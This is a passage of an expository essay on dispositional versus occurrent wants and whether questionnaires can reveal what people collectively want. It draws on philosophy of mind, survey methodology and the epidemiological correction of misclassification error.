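# Stated wants, dispositional wants and the collective will

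## Active wants, inactive wants and the idea of a collective will

Philosophers use "want" broadly to mean any favourable attitude towards a state of affairs, such as a craving for gin, a hope for peace or a preference for mangoes over peaches. Most of a person's wants are inactive at any given moment. A man absorbed in a crossword still wants his daughter to get well and his pension to be safe, though neither want is affecting him just then. Philosophers of mind call active wants occurrent and inactive ones dispositional, standing or latent. The distinction matters for anyone who tries to learn what people want by asking them, because a person answers a question at one moment, when only a few wants are active. One argument concludes that a questionnaire cannot reveal what a whole people wants. Judging that argument requires care about what an inactive want is and what it would mean for a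 people to want anything.

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman described a shopper who wants cheese, goes to the supermarket and comes out without any. If the shop had plenty and he had not lost his taste for cheese, the natural explanation is that the want never came to mind while he was shopping. It seems wrong to say that he stopped wanting cheese when he went in and started again when he left, or that the want was active the whole time, since an active want would have led him to the dairy counter. William Alston had already distinguished "aroused" wants from "latent" ones in a 1967 encyclopedia article on motives and motivation. Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) redrew the distinction as one between "occurrent" and "standing" wants, and these became the usual terms. For Goldman, an occurrent want is something going on in consciousness, and a standing want is a lasting propensity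 to have occurrent ones. The shopper therefore had a standing want for cheese throughout, but it did not become occurrent while he was in the supermarket.

Later philosophers have quarrelled with both halves of that definition.

### What makes a want active

Wanting something typically has many effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She makes herself a cup, or feels the urge to if she can't; she finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant; and her mind keeps returning to it. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. The most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics. A woman with a stammer tends to stammer, but she takes no steps towards stammering, and nobody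 would say that she wants to. Other theories treat pleasure, attention or the appearance of goodness as essential, while holistic theories require only that enough of these effects be present. The holistic notion suits the study of public opinion best, because people want many things they can do almost nothing to bring about, such as for a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do.

Goldman's view that an occurrent want must be conscious still has defenders, mostly among philosophers who think desire consists in pleasure or in a thing's seeming good. Hulse, Read and Schroeder objected in 2004 that, roughly, consciousness presents how things are, whereas a desire concerns how things should be, so a desire is the wrong sort of state to be part of consciousness. A simpler objection is that some wants move people without their noticing. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia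 of Philosophy, somebody who wants a new inkstand moves clumsily and destroys the old one, though the want doesn't affect their thoughts or feelings. If the want caused the clumsiness, it was active at that moment and shouldn't be classed with standing wants, which are inactive.

A second common account treats non-occurrent states as dispositions and occurrent states as their manifestations, as breaking is the manifestation of fragility. This account owes a great deal to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which used dispositions to explain much of what had traditionally been attributed to private, "ghostly" happenings. Both Ryle's friends and his critics tended to assume that a mental state is either a disposition or an occurrence, but not both. Alston attacked this assumption in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971). Glass is brittle because of something in its structure, and a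 person's psychological dispositions presumably also rest on some structure, most likely in the brain. Ryle thought it logically impossible for a disposition to be an actual state of that sort, while David Armstrong thought it logically necessary. Alston held that the concept of a disposition leaves the question open, and that it must be decided case by case on other grounds. If he was right, a dispositional want may still be something actual in the person, or even something going on.

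Gary Bartlett found both accounts inadequate. In *Occurrent states* (2017), he proposed that occurrent states are simply active states, meaning that they are internally active, as processes with marked fluctuations in their neural properties. In a companion paper, *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), he used this account to challenge functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects. He argued that if occurrent states are processes, functionalists can no longer identify states by purely abstract causal roles.

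A fourth account also defines occurrent wants by their activity, but looks for that activity outside the state itself. A want is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning that it is interacting causally with other mental states or with the systems that take in stimuli and produce movement. The account is attractive partly because it treats occurrent states as mental activity and standing states as part of a person's mental make-up. It also has a practical advantage for anyone studying what people want, since a survey researcher cannot observe fluctuations in a respondent's neurons but might find traces of a want's effects on thought, feeling and action. On this usage, a want is occurrent if it is now affecting what its owner thinks, feels or does, as it is in the inkstand case.

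### Whether an inactive want is a want

In the other half of his definition, Goldman treats a standing want as a propensity to have occurrent ones. Some philosophers think a propensity to have wants is no more a want than a propensity to catch colds is a cold, and hold the deflationary view that only occurrent desires are real. Take Ben, who desires a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time he isn't thinking about the skates, and on the deflationary view he has no desire for them then, only a tendency to start desiring them again every so often.

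The standard reply is that inactive wants explain things. Suppose Nora is in her boyfriend's kitchen and a new tin of tea catches her eye. She notices it, out of everything on the counter, because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available to her. Because she also has a standing desire to try new kinds, she is delighted to see that the tin holds one she has never tried. Neither desire need have been active before she saw the tin, so an explanation that used only active desires would seem to leave out part of why she noticed it and why she was delighted.

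The reply proves less than it seems to, because of a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes. Something in Nora must ground her disposition, and a sceptic can cite that ground as the cause of her noticing the tin without calling it a desire. The reply then supports only the claim that calling it a desire better fits ordinary thinking about the mind. This point about wording still matters when the aim is to find out what people want in the ordinary sense, since in that sense Ben wants skates all winter.

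*Mental fact and mental fiction* (2022) contains a halfway position, on which standing states such as desires are less real than episodes of consciousness. People don't encounter standing desires directly in the stream of thought, but posit them to explain thought and behaviour. Ascribing a desire to someone is therefore an attempt to model them. A comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates how such an ascription can still be true. No red stripe marks the equator where it crosses the Congo, but saying that the country lies on the equator still correctly describes its location.

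The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel denies that occurrent desires are a special kind of thing. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) applies to desire the general theory from his earlier paper, *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). On this account, to want one's daughter to do well at school is to be disposed to encourage her, to feel glad when she succeeds and anxious when she slacks, and to reject incompatible desires, such as that she drop out for a career in fashion. The want consists entirely of these dispositions, whatever the brain is doing. The same is true of wanting a beer from the fridge right now. The drinker is inclined to get one, would be disappointed to find none, and plans to fetch it when the game breaks for commercials. He also wants his fridge to have beer in it generally. Schwitzgebel places these two wants on one spectrum. They differ in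 how long the dispositions last, since those for the immediate want vanish as soon as he has the beer. A feeling of craving often accompanies the short-lived kind, but a craving without the other dispositions would be only a "wraith" of a desire.

If this is right, wanting a beer and wanting a well-stocked fridge are both dispositional, so a sceptic who accepts the first as a real want cannot reject the second for being dispositional. How long a want lasts is still distinct from whether it is active. A lifelong want can be active now, and a want for a beer can become inactive for ten seconds while the drinker watches a penalty. Schwitzgebel's view therefore leaves room for the distinction between active and inactive wants while undermining the idea that only active ones are wants. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, defends a very similar view of emotions. On that view,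 an active emotion is a dispositional state in the process of manifesting itself, and no separate state comes into being when it becomes active. Applied to desires, this means that Ben has one desire for skates, which manifests itself from time to time.

The dispositional view makes it hard to list what a person wants. Fitting the profile of a desire is a matter of degree, like being an extravert. Schwitzgebel's dieter, faced with chocolate cake, feels an urge to reach for it but also looks away and sincerely tells himself that he wants to refrain. His dispositions are mixed, so neither "he wants the cake" nor "he doesn't" quite fits him. Wants also don't come in countable units. Schwitzgebel gives 4,628,414 as a mock answer to the question of how many desires a person has, to make the point that no number would be right.

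### Being active and being noticed

Whether a want is active is separate from whether its owner knows about it, but the word "conscious" makes the two easy to confuse. A desire can be conscious in the sense that its owner is aware of having it, as I am conscious of my toes when I attend to them. It can also be conscious in the sense that it has a feel of its own that forms part of experience. A small child who is fretful because she wants to sleep may have the feeling in full without knowing what she wants.

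The two questions give four combinations.

| | The owner knows of the want | The owner does not know of the want |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nora wants tea and is filling the kettle | Someone who wants a new inkstand destroys the old one and takes it for an accident |
| Inactive | Ben wants new skates but is busy with his tax return | A widower wants company but sincerely denies it, though he brightens whenever a neighbour calls; at the moment he is asleep |

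A want can be dispositional without being hidden. Ben can report his want for skates as soon as anyone mentions skating. But the widower, if a researcher woke him and asked, would sincerely say that he was fine on his own. An unnoticed want, which some writers call an unaware preference, is one that a person has without knowing it, and it may be active or inactive.

The inkstand example shows that a person could conceivably have an active want without noticing it. It is poor evidence that anybody does, because a merely clumsy person could break the same inkstand. Only a wider pattern of behaviour, such as lingering at stationers' windows, would make the want the more likely explanation. The case for the widower's want rests on such a pattern, but a dispositionalist might still hesitate, because the widower's sincere denial is also one of the dispositions that count. Perhaps he, like the dieter,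 is somewhere between wanting and not wanting.

### Dispositions to form wants

A dispositional want is easily confused with a readiness to form a want. The epistemologist Robert Audi drew this distinction for belief in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). A person already holds some beliefs and only has to call them to mind, but would form others only on considering the question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces what researchers sometimes call tacit belief with the example of Ronald McDonald, the hamburger chain's clown. Hardly anyone has considered whether he was president of the United States, but everyone would agree at once that he wasn't. On Audi's distinction, one can say that most people were ready to believe this but did not already believe it.

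The same distinction applies to wants. Before Nora saw the tin, she had a dispositional want to try new kinds of tea. If she had never heard of that particular tea, she had no want for it, only a disposition to form one when she came across it.

In Audi's terms, a disposition has realisation conditions, the circumstances in which it shows itself, and manifestations, what happens in those circumstances. For a fragile vase, the blow is the realisation condition and the breaking is the manifestation. A dispositional want manifests in actions, feelings and thoughts directed at the thing wanted, whereas a disposition to form a want manifests in the arrival of the want. Stout likewise separates emotions, which are first-order dispositions, such as being angry with one's brother, from second-order dispositions of emotional sensitivity, such as having a short temper.

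In practice the two are often hard to separate, because new wants grow out of old ones. Philosophers call a want intrinsic when a person wants something at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental when they want it as a means to something else. A person who wants an end and learns that some measure would serve it will tend, if rational, to start wanting the measure. Suppose a council writes to ask residents whether they want a bypass. One resident has never thought about bypasses but has wanted a quiet street for years, so she ticks yes. She formed her want for the bypass because of the letter, but she already wanted quiet, and was shutting her windows and complaining about lorries long before the council wrote. Whether the survey found a want or created one depends on which of these wants is meant. Some psychologists and philosophers go much further and hold that people form many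 of their preferences as they answer.

### Preferences, elicitation and the will of a group

Economists and survey researchers mostly speak of preferences, and a preference is a comparison. A woman who wants both tea and coffee prefers tea if she ranks it higher. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, or would choose, when asked. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from her choices, as when she buys tea although coffee is available beside it at the same price. That inference can be wrong. An observer at the exit of Goldman's supermarket would have wrongly concluded that the shopper did not want cheese.

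Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want by asking them questions or giving them choices, such as a postal questionnaire or a laboratory auction. An idealised want is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as having fuller information or reflecting for longer, and it may differ from anything she wants now.

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, shows how to work out the strength of a person's preferences from the way she ranks her options. In the classic result, from 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this by including gambles among the options. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. A theorist offers her either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and varies *p* until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, then on a scale where C is worth 0 and A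 is worth 1, B is worth 0.7. The method assumes that she is minimally rational and that her rankings hold steady while the theorist collects them, but dispositions can change with a person's mood and alertness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is more ready to act for the good of a child, Cecilia, in a good mood than in a low one, and when wide awake than when half asleep. It would be odd to conclude that he wants her good less whenever he is tired. A measurement taken on one occasion may therefore reflect his state at the time rather than the strength of his want.

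The phrase "collective will" has two readings. It can mean some combination of the members' wants, such as what most of them want, or the option with the highest total once a theorist has put their preferences on a common scale. It can also mean something that the group wills as a body, as with Rousseau's general will, which he distinguished from the sum of private wills. The two can conflict. All thirty singers in a choir might privately prefer to skip Thursday's rehearsal, so that any sensible combination of their wants favors skipping it, while the choir, by its own rules and an earlier vote, is still resolved to rehearse.

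The first reading also requires deciding which wants to combine. If only the wants active in people this afternoon count, the result may be that the group wants dinner. Combining their dispositional wants, or what they would want if better informed, may give a quite different result. If inactive wants count, a pollster who misses them, or misses wants people haven't noticed in themselves, may get the collective will itself wrong. On the second reading, even a perfect record of every member's wants would not settle what the group wills.

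## The argument that a questionnaire cannot reach what people want

Suppose a government posts a questionnaire to every adult in the country, everyone replies honestly, and the clerks add up the answers correctly. According to the argument, the government still could not learn what its people want. The argument assumes honest answers and a full response because real polls lack both, which is already a reason to doubt them.

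1. What a people wants depends on what its members want.
2. Most of what people want, they want dispositionally, so most of their wants are inactive when the questionnaire arrives.
3. A questionnaire collects answers, and respondents form their answers at the moment of answering.
4. People can answer truly about a dispositional want only if they know they have it.
5. People do not know about all of their dispositional wants.
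6. So even sincere answers omit some wants and misstate others.
7. Adding up the answers does not restore the missing wants or correct the misstated ones.
8. So a questionnaire cannot reveal what a whole people wants.

Steps 6 and 8 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. A follower of Rousseau would reject step 1 but would hardly trust the questionnaire more as a result.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Inactive wants alone are not much of an obstacle, since Ben could report his want for skates whenever anyone asked. The argument requires wants that people don't know they have, and some reason to think such wants exist.

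### Why a disposition is hard to know from the inside

People usually seem to know what they want better than anyone else does. Jared Peterson's doctoral dissertation, *A Puzzle about Desire* (2017), gives the example of Carson, whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert during a heat wave. Carson walks for help and runs out of water. He knows that he wants water, could hardly be wrong about it, and doesn't need to watch himself search for water to find out. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning highly secure knowledge that a person gets in a way nobody else can.

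Peterson's puzzle, which he also set out in a journal article called *A puzzle about desire*, is that privileged access fits badly with the standard theory of what desires are. He lists three claims, each plausible by itself:

- All desires are dispositional states.
- We have privileged access to some of our desires.
- We do not have privileged access to any dispositional state.

These claims cannot all be true. The claim that nobody has privileged access to a disposition matters most for the questionnaire, and Peterson takes the basic case for it from the philosopher Brie Gertler. To know that she is disposed to act in some way, a person has to know what she would do under certain conditions. She probably cannot discover by introspection everything that would shape her conduct in a situation she has never faced. She may have to work out what she would do from how she has behaved before,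 and a friend who had watched her could do the same.

Peterson compares introspection with eyesight. Someone who sees a vase shatter can infer that it was fragile, but can't see the fragility itself. In the same way, a person looking inward may notice a pang or a passing thought that a want has produced, but has to infer the want. Alvin Goldman, who devised the example of the shopper and the cheese, also thought it hard to see how introspection could register a disposition directly. The problem remains even if a disposition is the same thing as its underlying structure, as a sugar cube's solubility might be its crystalline structure. People can't see the crystalline structure of sugar, and the difficulty of neuroscience suggests that they can't inspect the corresponding structures in their own brains either.

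If Carson seems to himself to have a sensation such as pain, then he has it. *A puzzle about desire* notes that a person can be wrong about a dispositional state. For example, a man can feel certain that he wants to live in the country, move there, and find that he has almost none of the inclinations that wanting it would involve.

Even someone looking for a disposition can be misled about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects cases that philosophers devised to show that "it would break if struck" does not mean the same as "it is disposed to break when struck". A fragile glass wrapped in packing material survives a blow because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish isn't disposed to break when struck, but it would break if the sound of the blow made a man nearby so angry that he tore it up, so it mimics fragility. Another case involves a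 "fink", a device attached to a dead electrical wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tested the wire would find it live, even though it was dead until they tested it.

All three have close counterparts among wants. The widower who wants company may also dread being a burden, and the dread may mask the want whenever a neighbour invites him in. He notices that he keeps refusing and reasonably concludes that he likes being alone. A husband who goes to the opera every month for his wife's sake may come to think that he wants opera. A question can act as a fink, as the council's letter about the bypass did. The resident would have said yes at any time if asked, but she didn't want a bypass until the letter came.

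Some philosophers answer that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck. Similarly, the widower would be disposed to seek company when he isn't afraid of being a burden. This may well be a better description of him, but it makes his want harder for him to discover, because he has to know how he would behave in a frame of mind he is never in.

How strongly the puzzle supports the argument against questionnaires depends on which of the three claims is false. Peterson rejects the claim that all desires are dispositional. He argues that some desires have a feel, which he calls attraction, and that no disposition does. People can know these desires by entertaining a thought and noticing whether it attracts them. That secures Carson's knowledge of his thirst, but it helps less when a pollster asks about a lasting want, because *A puzzle about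 desire* expresses doubt that even a felt desire gives secure knowledge of a dispositional one behind it. Michael Smith, who holds that desires are dispositions to act, told Peterson that he would instead allow privileged access to some dispositions. If Smith is right, the puzzle does not support the argument for wants to which people have such access. Other philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, think privileged access is much rarer than people suppose, which would make the argument against questionnaires stronger.

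None of these positions shows that people are ignorant of their wants. People can know a fact without having privileged access to it, as most parents know what their children want for their birthdays. In an example Peterson takes from Krista Lawlor, Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She concludes that she wants another child, and saying so leaves her feeling settled. Peterson allows that people sometimes learn their wants this way, but he objects that Katherine's partner could draw the same conclusion if she told him what she had felt, and that the conclusion could be wrong. Perhaps she envied the announcement and really wants to have such news to tell, rather than another child.

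This shows only that people often have to infer their dispositional wants and can infer them wrongly, not how often they do. A questionnaire makes the inference harder because it allows a few seconds for something that may have taken Katherine weeks. Lawlor also describes people who ascribe a desire to themselves on very little evidence because they want the matter settled, and someone trying to finish a form has good reason to want that.

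### Four routes to a wrong answer

A sincere respondent can go wrong in four ways. Suppose a town council asks residents what they would like it to do.

One man has wanted public toilets in the park for years, because his elderly father won't walk far without them. But he drove into a pothole this morning, so he writes "mend the roads" on the questionnaire. He didn't think of the toilets, just as the shopper in the supermarket didn't think of the cheese. He would be annoyed with himself if anyone reminded him.

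The widower reads a question about a weekly lunch club for older residents and ticks "not interested". Reminding him wouldn't help, because he hasn't noticed the want and would deny it again.

A third resident asks for more police on her street. She has noticed that she wants something, but has misdescribed it. She dislikes walking home in the dark, and better street lamps would satisfy her completely, while a patrol car passing twice a night would not. Katherine's mistake, if she made one, is of this kind. It causes a survey to miss a want the person has and record one she doesn't have.

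The last resident wants a bus to the hospital. She knows this and is thinking about it as she opens the envelope. But the council has asked her to rank five projects, and none of them is a bus. Her answers may all be true, but they don't show that she wants one.

None of these people is lying, and the widower isn't hiding anything, so techniques for encouraging honesty won't help them. One such technique is randomised response, which protects people with something to hide. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) covers it in a review of how the wording, form and placement of questions affect answers. In a simple version of the technique, respondents secretly toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. The interviewer can't tell what a particular yes means, but a researcher can still work out the overall share of respondents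 whose true answer is yes.

A council that tries to fix one of these problems can easily make another worse. A list of options reminds people of wants they had forgotten, but leaves out any that its author didn't think of. An open question allows any answer, but people can only give the ones that come to mind. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center used both forms to ask which one issue had mattered most to people, and got very different answers. *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, a comparison by the American health policy organisation KFF, treats the two forms as measuring different things. Open questions show what is at the front of voters' minds, while closed ones collect opinions on listed issues that may not be. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* found that, on balance, open questions do pick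 up people's important concerns. That counts against the idea that what comes to mind is accidental, though it can't show that every important concern comes to mind.

### The arithmetic of misreporting

How much do these errors matter once a pollster adds up the answers? Take a single want that the questionnaire mentions, and suppose that a share *p* of the population has it. Of those people, a share *m* deny it. Of the people who lack the want, a share *f* claim it. The share who report the want is then

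*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term is the share of people who have the want and report it, and the second is the share who report it without having it. Suppose 60% of a town want a lunch club, 40% of those people fail to report it, and 10% of everyone else report it wrongly. Then *q* = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the survey records minority support for a club that a clear majority wants. It would also record 40% in a second town where only 40% want a club and nobody makes a mistake, so the council cannot distinguish the two towns by their totals.

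Other towns could report the same figure.

| Share with the want (*p*) | Share of those who deny it (*m*) | Share of the rest who claim it (*f*) | Reported share (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% | nobody left to claim it | 40% |
| 0% | nobody left to deny it | 40% | 40% |

In the town where *m* is 15% and *f* is 10%, the errors cancel because as many people wrongly deny the want as wrongly claim it, or *pm* = (1 − *p*)*f*. Here 6 people in every 100 make each mistake, so the council gets the right total even though 12 in 100 answered wrongly. If it then invites everyone who said yes to a lunch, 6 of every 40 guests won't want to be there. In general, the errors need not cancel. With *p* at 60% and *m* at 40%, they would cancel only if 60% of the people who don't want a club said they did.

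A larger sample does not help either. With 1,000 respondents chosen at random, the usual 95% margin of error on a reported 40% is about 3 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3 points. But the larger survey only gives the council a more precise estimate of *q*, which is 40% in the first town, when the council needs to know *p*, which is 60%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. In their terms, 1 − *m* is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a real case, and 1 − *f* is its specificity, the chance that it clears somebody who is well. Multiplying out the formula gives *q* = *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*), and solving for *p*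 gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For the first town, this gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.60, which is correct. The correction is undefined when *m* + *f* = 1, because the denominator is zero. In that case, people who have the want are exactly as likely to say yes as people who lack it, so their answers carry no information about the want.

The correction requires *m* and *f*, which can't be worked out from the total. Suppose the council trusts its figure of 10% for *f* but has only a rough idea of *m*. If *m* is 20%, a reported 40% means that about 43% want the club. If *m* is 50%, it means that 75% do. Epidemiologists usually get these error rates from a validation study, which compares the test with a more accurate one. Edwards and colleagues correct the result of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test.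 Using error rates from a separate study that had checked the rapid test against a laboratory assay, they got a corrected estimate of 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because only 32 people in the validation study were free of HIV.

A council would face the same limit. Suppose it could somehow find 100 residents who certainly had the want and 100 who certainly lacked it, and use them to measure *m* and *f*. By the same variance formula, its corrected figure for the first town would still be uncertain by about 12 points either way, however many people answered the main survey.

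Finding those residents is the harder part. HIV researchers have a laboratory assay that everyone accepts as the better test, but there is no equivalent for wanting company. The council could compare answers with what people do, but the same choices can fit several different sets of wants. It could also compare them with what people say after a long conversation, but that is another self-report.

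Statisticians can partly get around this problem. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, a review, describes methods that fit a model to the data and, under certain conditions, estimate a test's error rates without a definitive classification to compare it with. So *p* can sometimes be estimated without a perfect test. But these methods rely on assumptions, commonly that several imperfect tests make their mistakes independently of one another. That is hard to believe in the widower's case, because if he hasn't noticed that he wants company, he will probably deny it however many ways the council asks.

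Error rates also differ from one want to another. Peterson accepts that people can infer a desire for food from a hunger pang more reliably than Katherine can infer a desire for a child. But he points out that anyone who calls such an inference reliable has to say which class of inferences it belongs to, since the same judgement can be classed as an inference about desires, an inference about bodily desires or an inference Katherine made on a certain day in June. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is a practical problem for pollsters, because an *m* measured on wants for food, or even for bus routes, may be useless for correcting answers about loneliness.

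### Which premises hold

Most theories of desire support the premise that most wants are dispositional. The premise is false on the deflationary view, which counts only occurrent desires as real. But someone who held that view and still hoped to learn what the public wants would have to ask about people's dispositions to form desires, which are no easier to know by introspection than dispositional wants.

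It is also true that people form their answers when they answer, but the want an answer reports can be older than the answer. A woman giving her date of birth forms her answer on the spot too, though the fact she reports is old. Arguably the question even helps, by making an inactive want active just when somebody asks about it. The premise does show that the form of the question can affect the answer. Schuman and Stanley Presser found that the share of people who say "don't know" depends on how far the interviewer encourages that reply. Schuman (2012), *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, describes another case. A medical society asked his survey centre at the University of Michigan to measure support for using pound animals in research, and he agreed on condition that an opponent helped to write the questions. The two sides settled most of the wording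 but couldn't agree on two questions, so Schuman put each side's version to a different part of the sample. The change of wording made little difference to the result on one question and a clear difference on the other.

The premise that a true answer requires knowledge is false as it stands, because a guess can be true. More importantly, a want can shape a person's answer without the person knowing about it. If the council asks the widower whether he is lonely, he will think about himself and say no. If it asks whether he would like soup and a game of cards on Tuesdays, he may think about the soup and the cards, find the prospect pleasant and say yes. A want he hasn't noticed has then produced a true answer. Alex Byrne has argued that people often learn what they want in something like this way, by considering whether a thing is desirable instead of examining their own minds. The method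 can go wrong. In one of Byrne's examples, a listless man judges that cycling would be desirable but still doesn't want to go, and he would add to *f*. So the argument should claim only that answers are unreliable when neither knowledge nor the want itself is guiding them.

People very likely have some wants they don't know about, since nothing guarantees that they will notice every disposition they have, and several things can mislead them. Finding out how many such wants there are requires experiments on self-report, because philosophy about introspection cannot supply a figure for *m*.

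The formula also assumes that everybody either has the want or lacks it, but many people are somewhere in between. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, points out that one person can have conflicting dispositions to act, as Schwitzgebel's dieter does. If a tenth of the town has conflicting dispositions about the lunch club, then *p* depends on where the researcher draws the line between having the want and lacking it, and some apparent misreporting comes from people with mixed dispositions having to answer yes or no.

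As the arithmetic shows, adding up answers does not in general correct them. But if the error rates stay the same from year to year, the totals can still show the direction of change. With *m* at 40% and *f* at 10%, a rise in *p* from 50% to 60% moves the reported share from 35% to 40%. The survey understates both the level and the rise, but it correctly shows that more people want the club. Large majorities are also more likely than small ones to show up in the totals. With the same error rates, if 90% of people want something, 55% still report wanting it. KFF found that the economy was voters' top issue whichever way it asked.

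So the premises support only the conclusion that a questionnaire does not *reliably* reveal what people want, because its total can be badly wrong and nothing in the total shows whether it is. They do not support the stronger conclusion that a questionnaire *cannot* reveal what people want. Answers would reveal nothing only if *m* and *f* added up to 1, and nothing in the argument shows that they come close. If both were 5%, a want that 60% of people had would show up as 59%. Even so, the weaker conclusion can matter in practice. If 60% of people have a want and 10% of the others wrongly claim it, the survey will show less than a majority once more than about 23% of the people who have the want fail to report it.

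Schuman warns against both "survey fundamentalism", which accepts poll numbers as a literal picture of public opinion, and "survey cynicism", which dismisses them as worthless. The argument refutes survey fundamentalism, but its last step makes the mistake of survey cynicism. Schuman said that if he had no other good evidence about New Yorkers' views on bicycle lanes, he would take into account the answers to a single reasonable question put to a reasonable sample. He would not treat the percentage as an unofficial referendum, and he would want to know whether the respondents had ever used a bicycle lane or been bothered by a bicycle in one.

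"Cannot" is accurate in one case, the woman who wants a bus to the hospital. The form has no place to report that want, so *m* is 1, *f* is 0, and the reported share is zero whether one resident wants the bus or all of them do. The fault is in the council's list, and a different questionnaire could fix it.

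## The case for taking people at their word

Someone who trusts questionnaires can accept much of the argument against them, including that most wants are inactive when the questionnaire arrives, that dispositions are hard to inspect, and that respondents work out their answers on the spot. They can reply that asking about a want is an ordinary way to make it active, and that people can answer without inspecting a disposition. On this view, some answers can't be inaccurate reports because they aren't reports.

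### Asking as a trigger

A dispositional want can show itself when someone is asked about it, as Ben's does when somebody mentions skating. Asking can even reveal a want that watching someone would miss. A friend who met Goldman's shopper at the till and asked whether he had wanted any cheese would have learned that he had, though there was none in his basket.

How well this works depends on what people are asked about. The man who hit a pothole would have said yes at once if the council had asked whether he wanted toilets in the park. A defender of questionnaires should therefore favour long lists of specific questions, even though no list will cover everything.

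People who say "yes" may also be reporting a want that the question created, as with the bypass. That doesn't matter if the council only needs to know what people want now, but to find out what they wanted before it wrote to them, it has to look for earlier signs of the want.

Unnoticed wants are harder for the defender. A question about a lunch club may well activate the widower's want for company. He feels a moment's pleasure at the idea, then the familiar dread of being a burden, and ticks "not interested" even though the want is still active. The remaining argument against questionnaires therefore concerns wants that people fail to recognise even when a question has activated them.

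### Looking at the thing wanted

Dispositions are hard to see from the inside, but several philosophers argue that people recognise their wants without looking inward. They build on an observation about belief in Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). When someone is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the state of the world, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call the question about her belief transparent because she answers it by considering the question about the world.

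Richard Moran, Alex Byrne and Jordi Fernández each extended the idea to wants. Applied to a question about a lunch club on Tuesdays, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The respondent reads the question, which is about her own mind: does she want a lunch club?
2. She swaps it for a question about the club: would it be a good thing to have?
3. She thinks about the food, the company, the walk there and what else she might do on a Tuesday.
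4. If the club seems desirable, she concludes that she wants it.

None of these steps requires her to examine a disposition. This makes Peterson's comparison with eyesight, in which a person can see a vase break but can't see its fragility, much less convincing, because she was never trying to observe a disposition.

The three philosophers disagree about why the procedure works. In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Byrne treats it as a usually reliable rule of inference, because people tend to want what they take to be desirable. In *Transparent Minds* (2013), Fernández argues that a person's grounds for a want, such as an urge or another want that it would serve, are also grounds for believing that she has it, so she can form the belief without examining the want. Moran gives her a more active part in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When she considers whether the club is worth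 having, she is making up her mind, and she knows the result because she decided it.

Ashwell finds the procedure a promising account of how people know their beliefs but doubts that it works for desires. A person can find out whether she believes there is coffee in the cupboard by thinking about the cupboard, without thinking about herself. Wanting a cup is different, because she may love the taste and also want to sleep tonight. She can work out what is good and bad about coffee by thinking about it, but in Ashwell's view she must also attend to her own feelings to know whether she wants a cup.

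If Ashwell is right, respondents can still often learn what they want, but part of the difficulty with introspection returns. The widower has to judge his own reaction to the lunch club as well as think about the club itself, and he could easily mistake his dread for a lack of interest in lunch.

Krista Lawlor's objection is about wants a person already has. Her Katherine could weigh the reasons for another child, decide that a second would be best for everyone, and still wonder whether she wants one. Deciding that something is desirable doesn't settle whether she already wanted it. Lawlor thinks Katherine finds that out by working out what causes her feelings, as she did with the outgrown clothes. A respondent who follows the transparent procedure may therefore report a want she has just formed by reasoning and miss an older one that conflicts with it.

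Byrne can fairly reply that his rule only has to be reliable, and a few cases like Katherine's don't make it unreliable. But its reliability is then an empirical matter, and it may be different for wanting soup than for wanting children. A follower of Moran can reply more boldly that if Katherine's conclusion commits her to having the child, she has stated her position, and her older longings don't make that statement false.

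### Answers that decide something

A waiter asks a diner whether he would like soup or salad, and the diner says soup. The waiter brings the soup, even though the diner's face lit up at the word "salad". He treats the answer as an order, not as evidence about the diner's appetites to be weighed against his expression. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin discussed utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The diner's order and a vote are both utterances of this kind.

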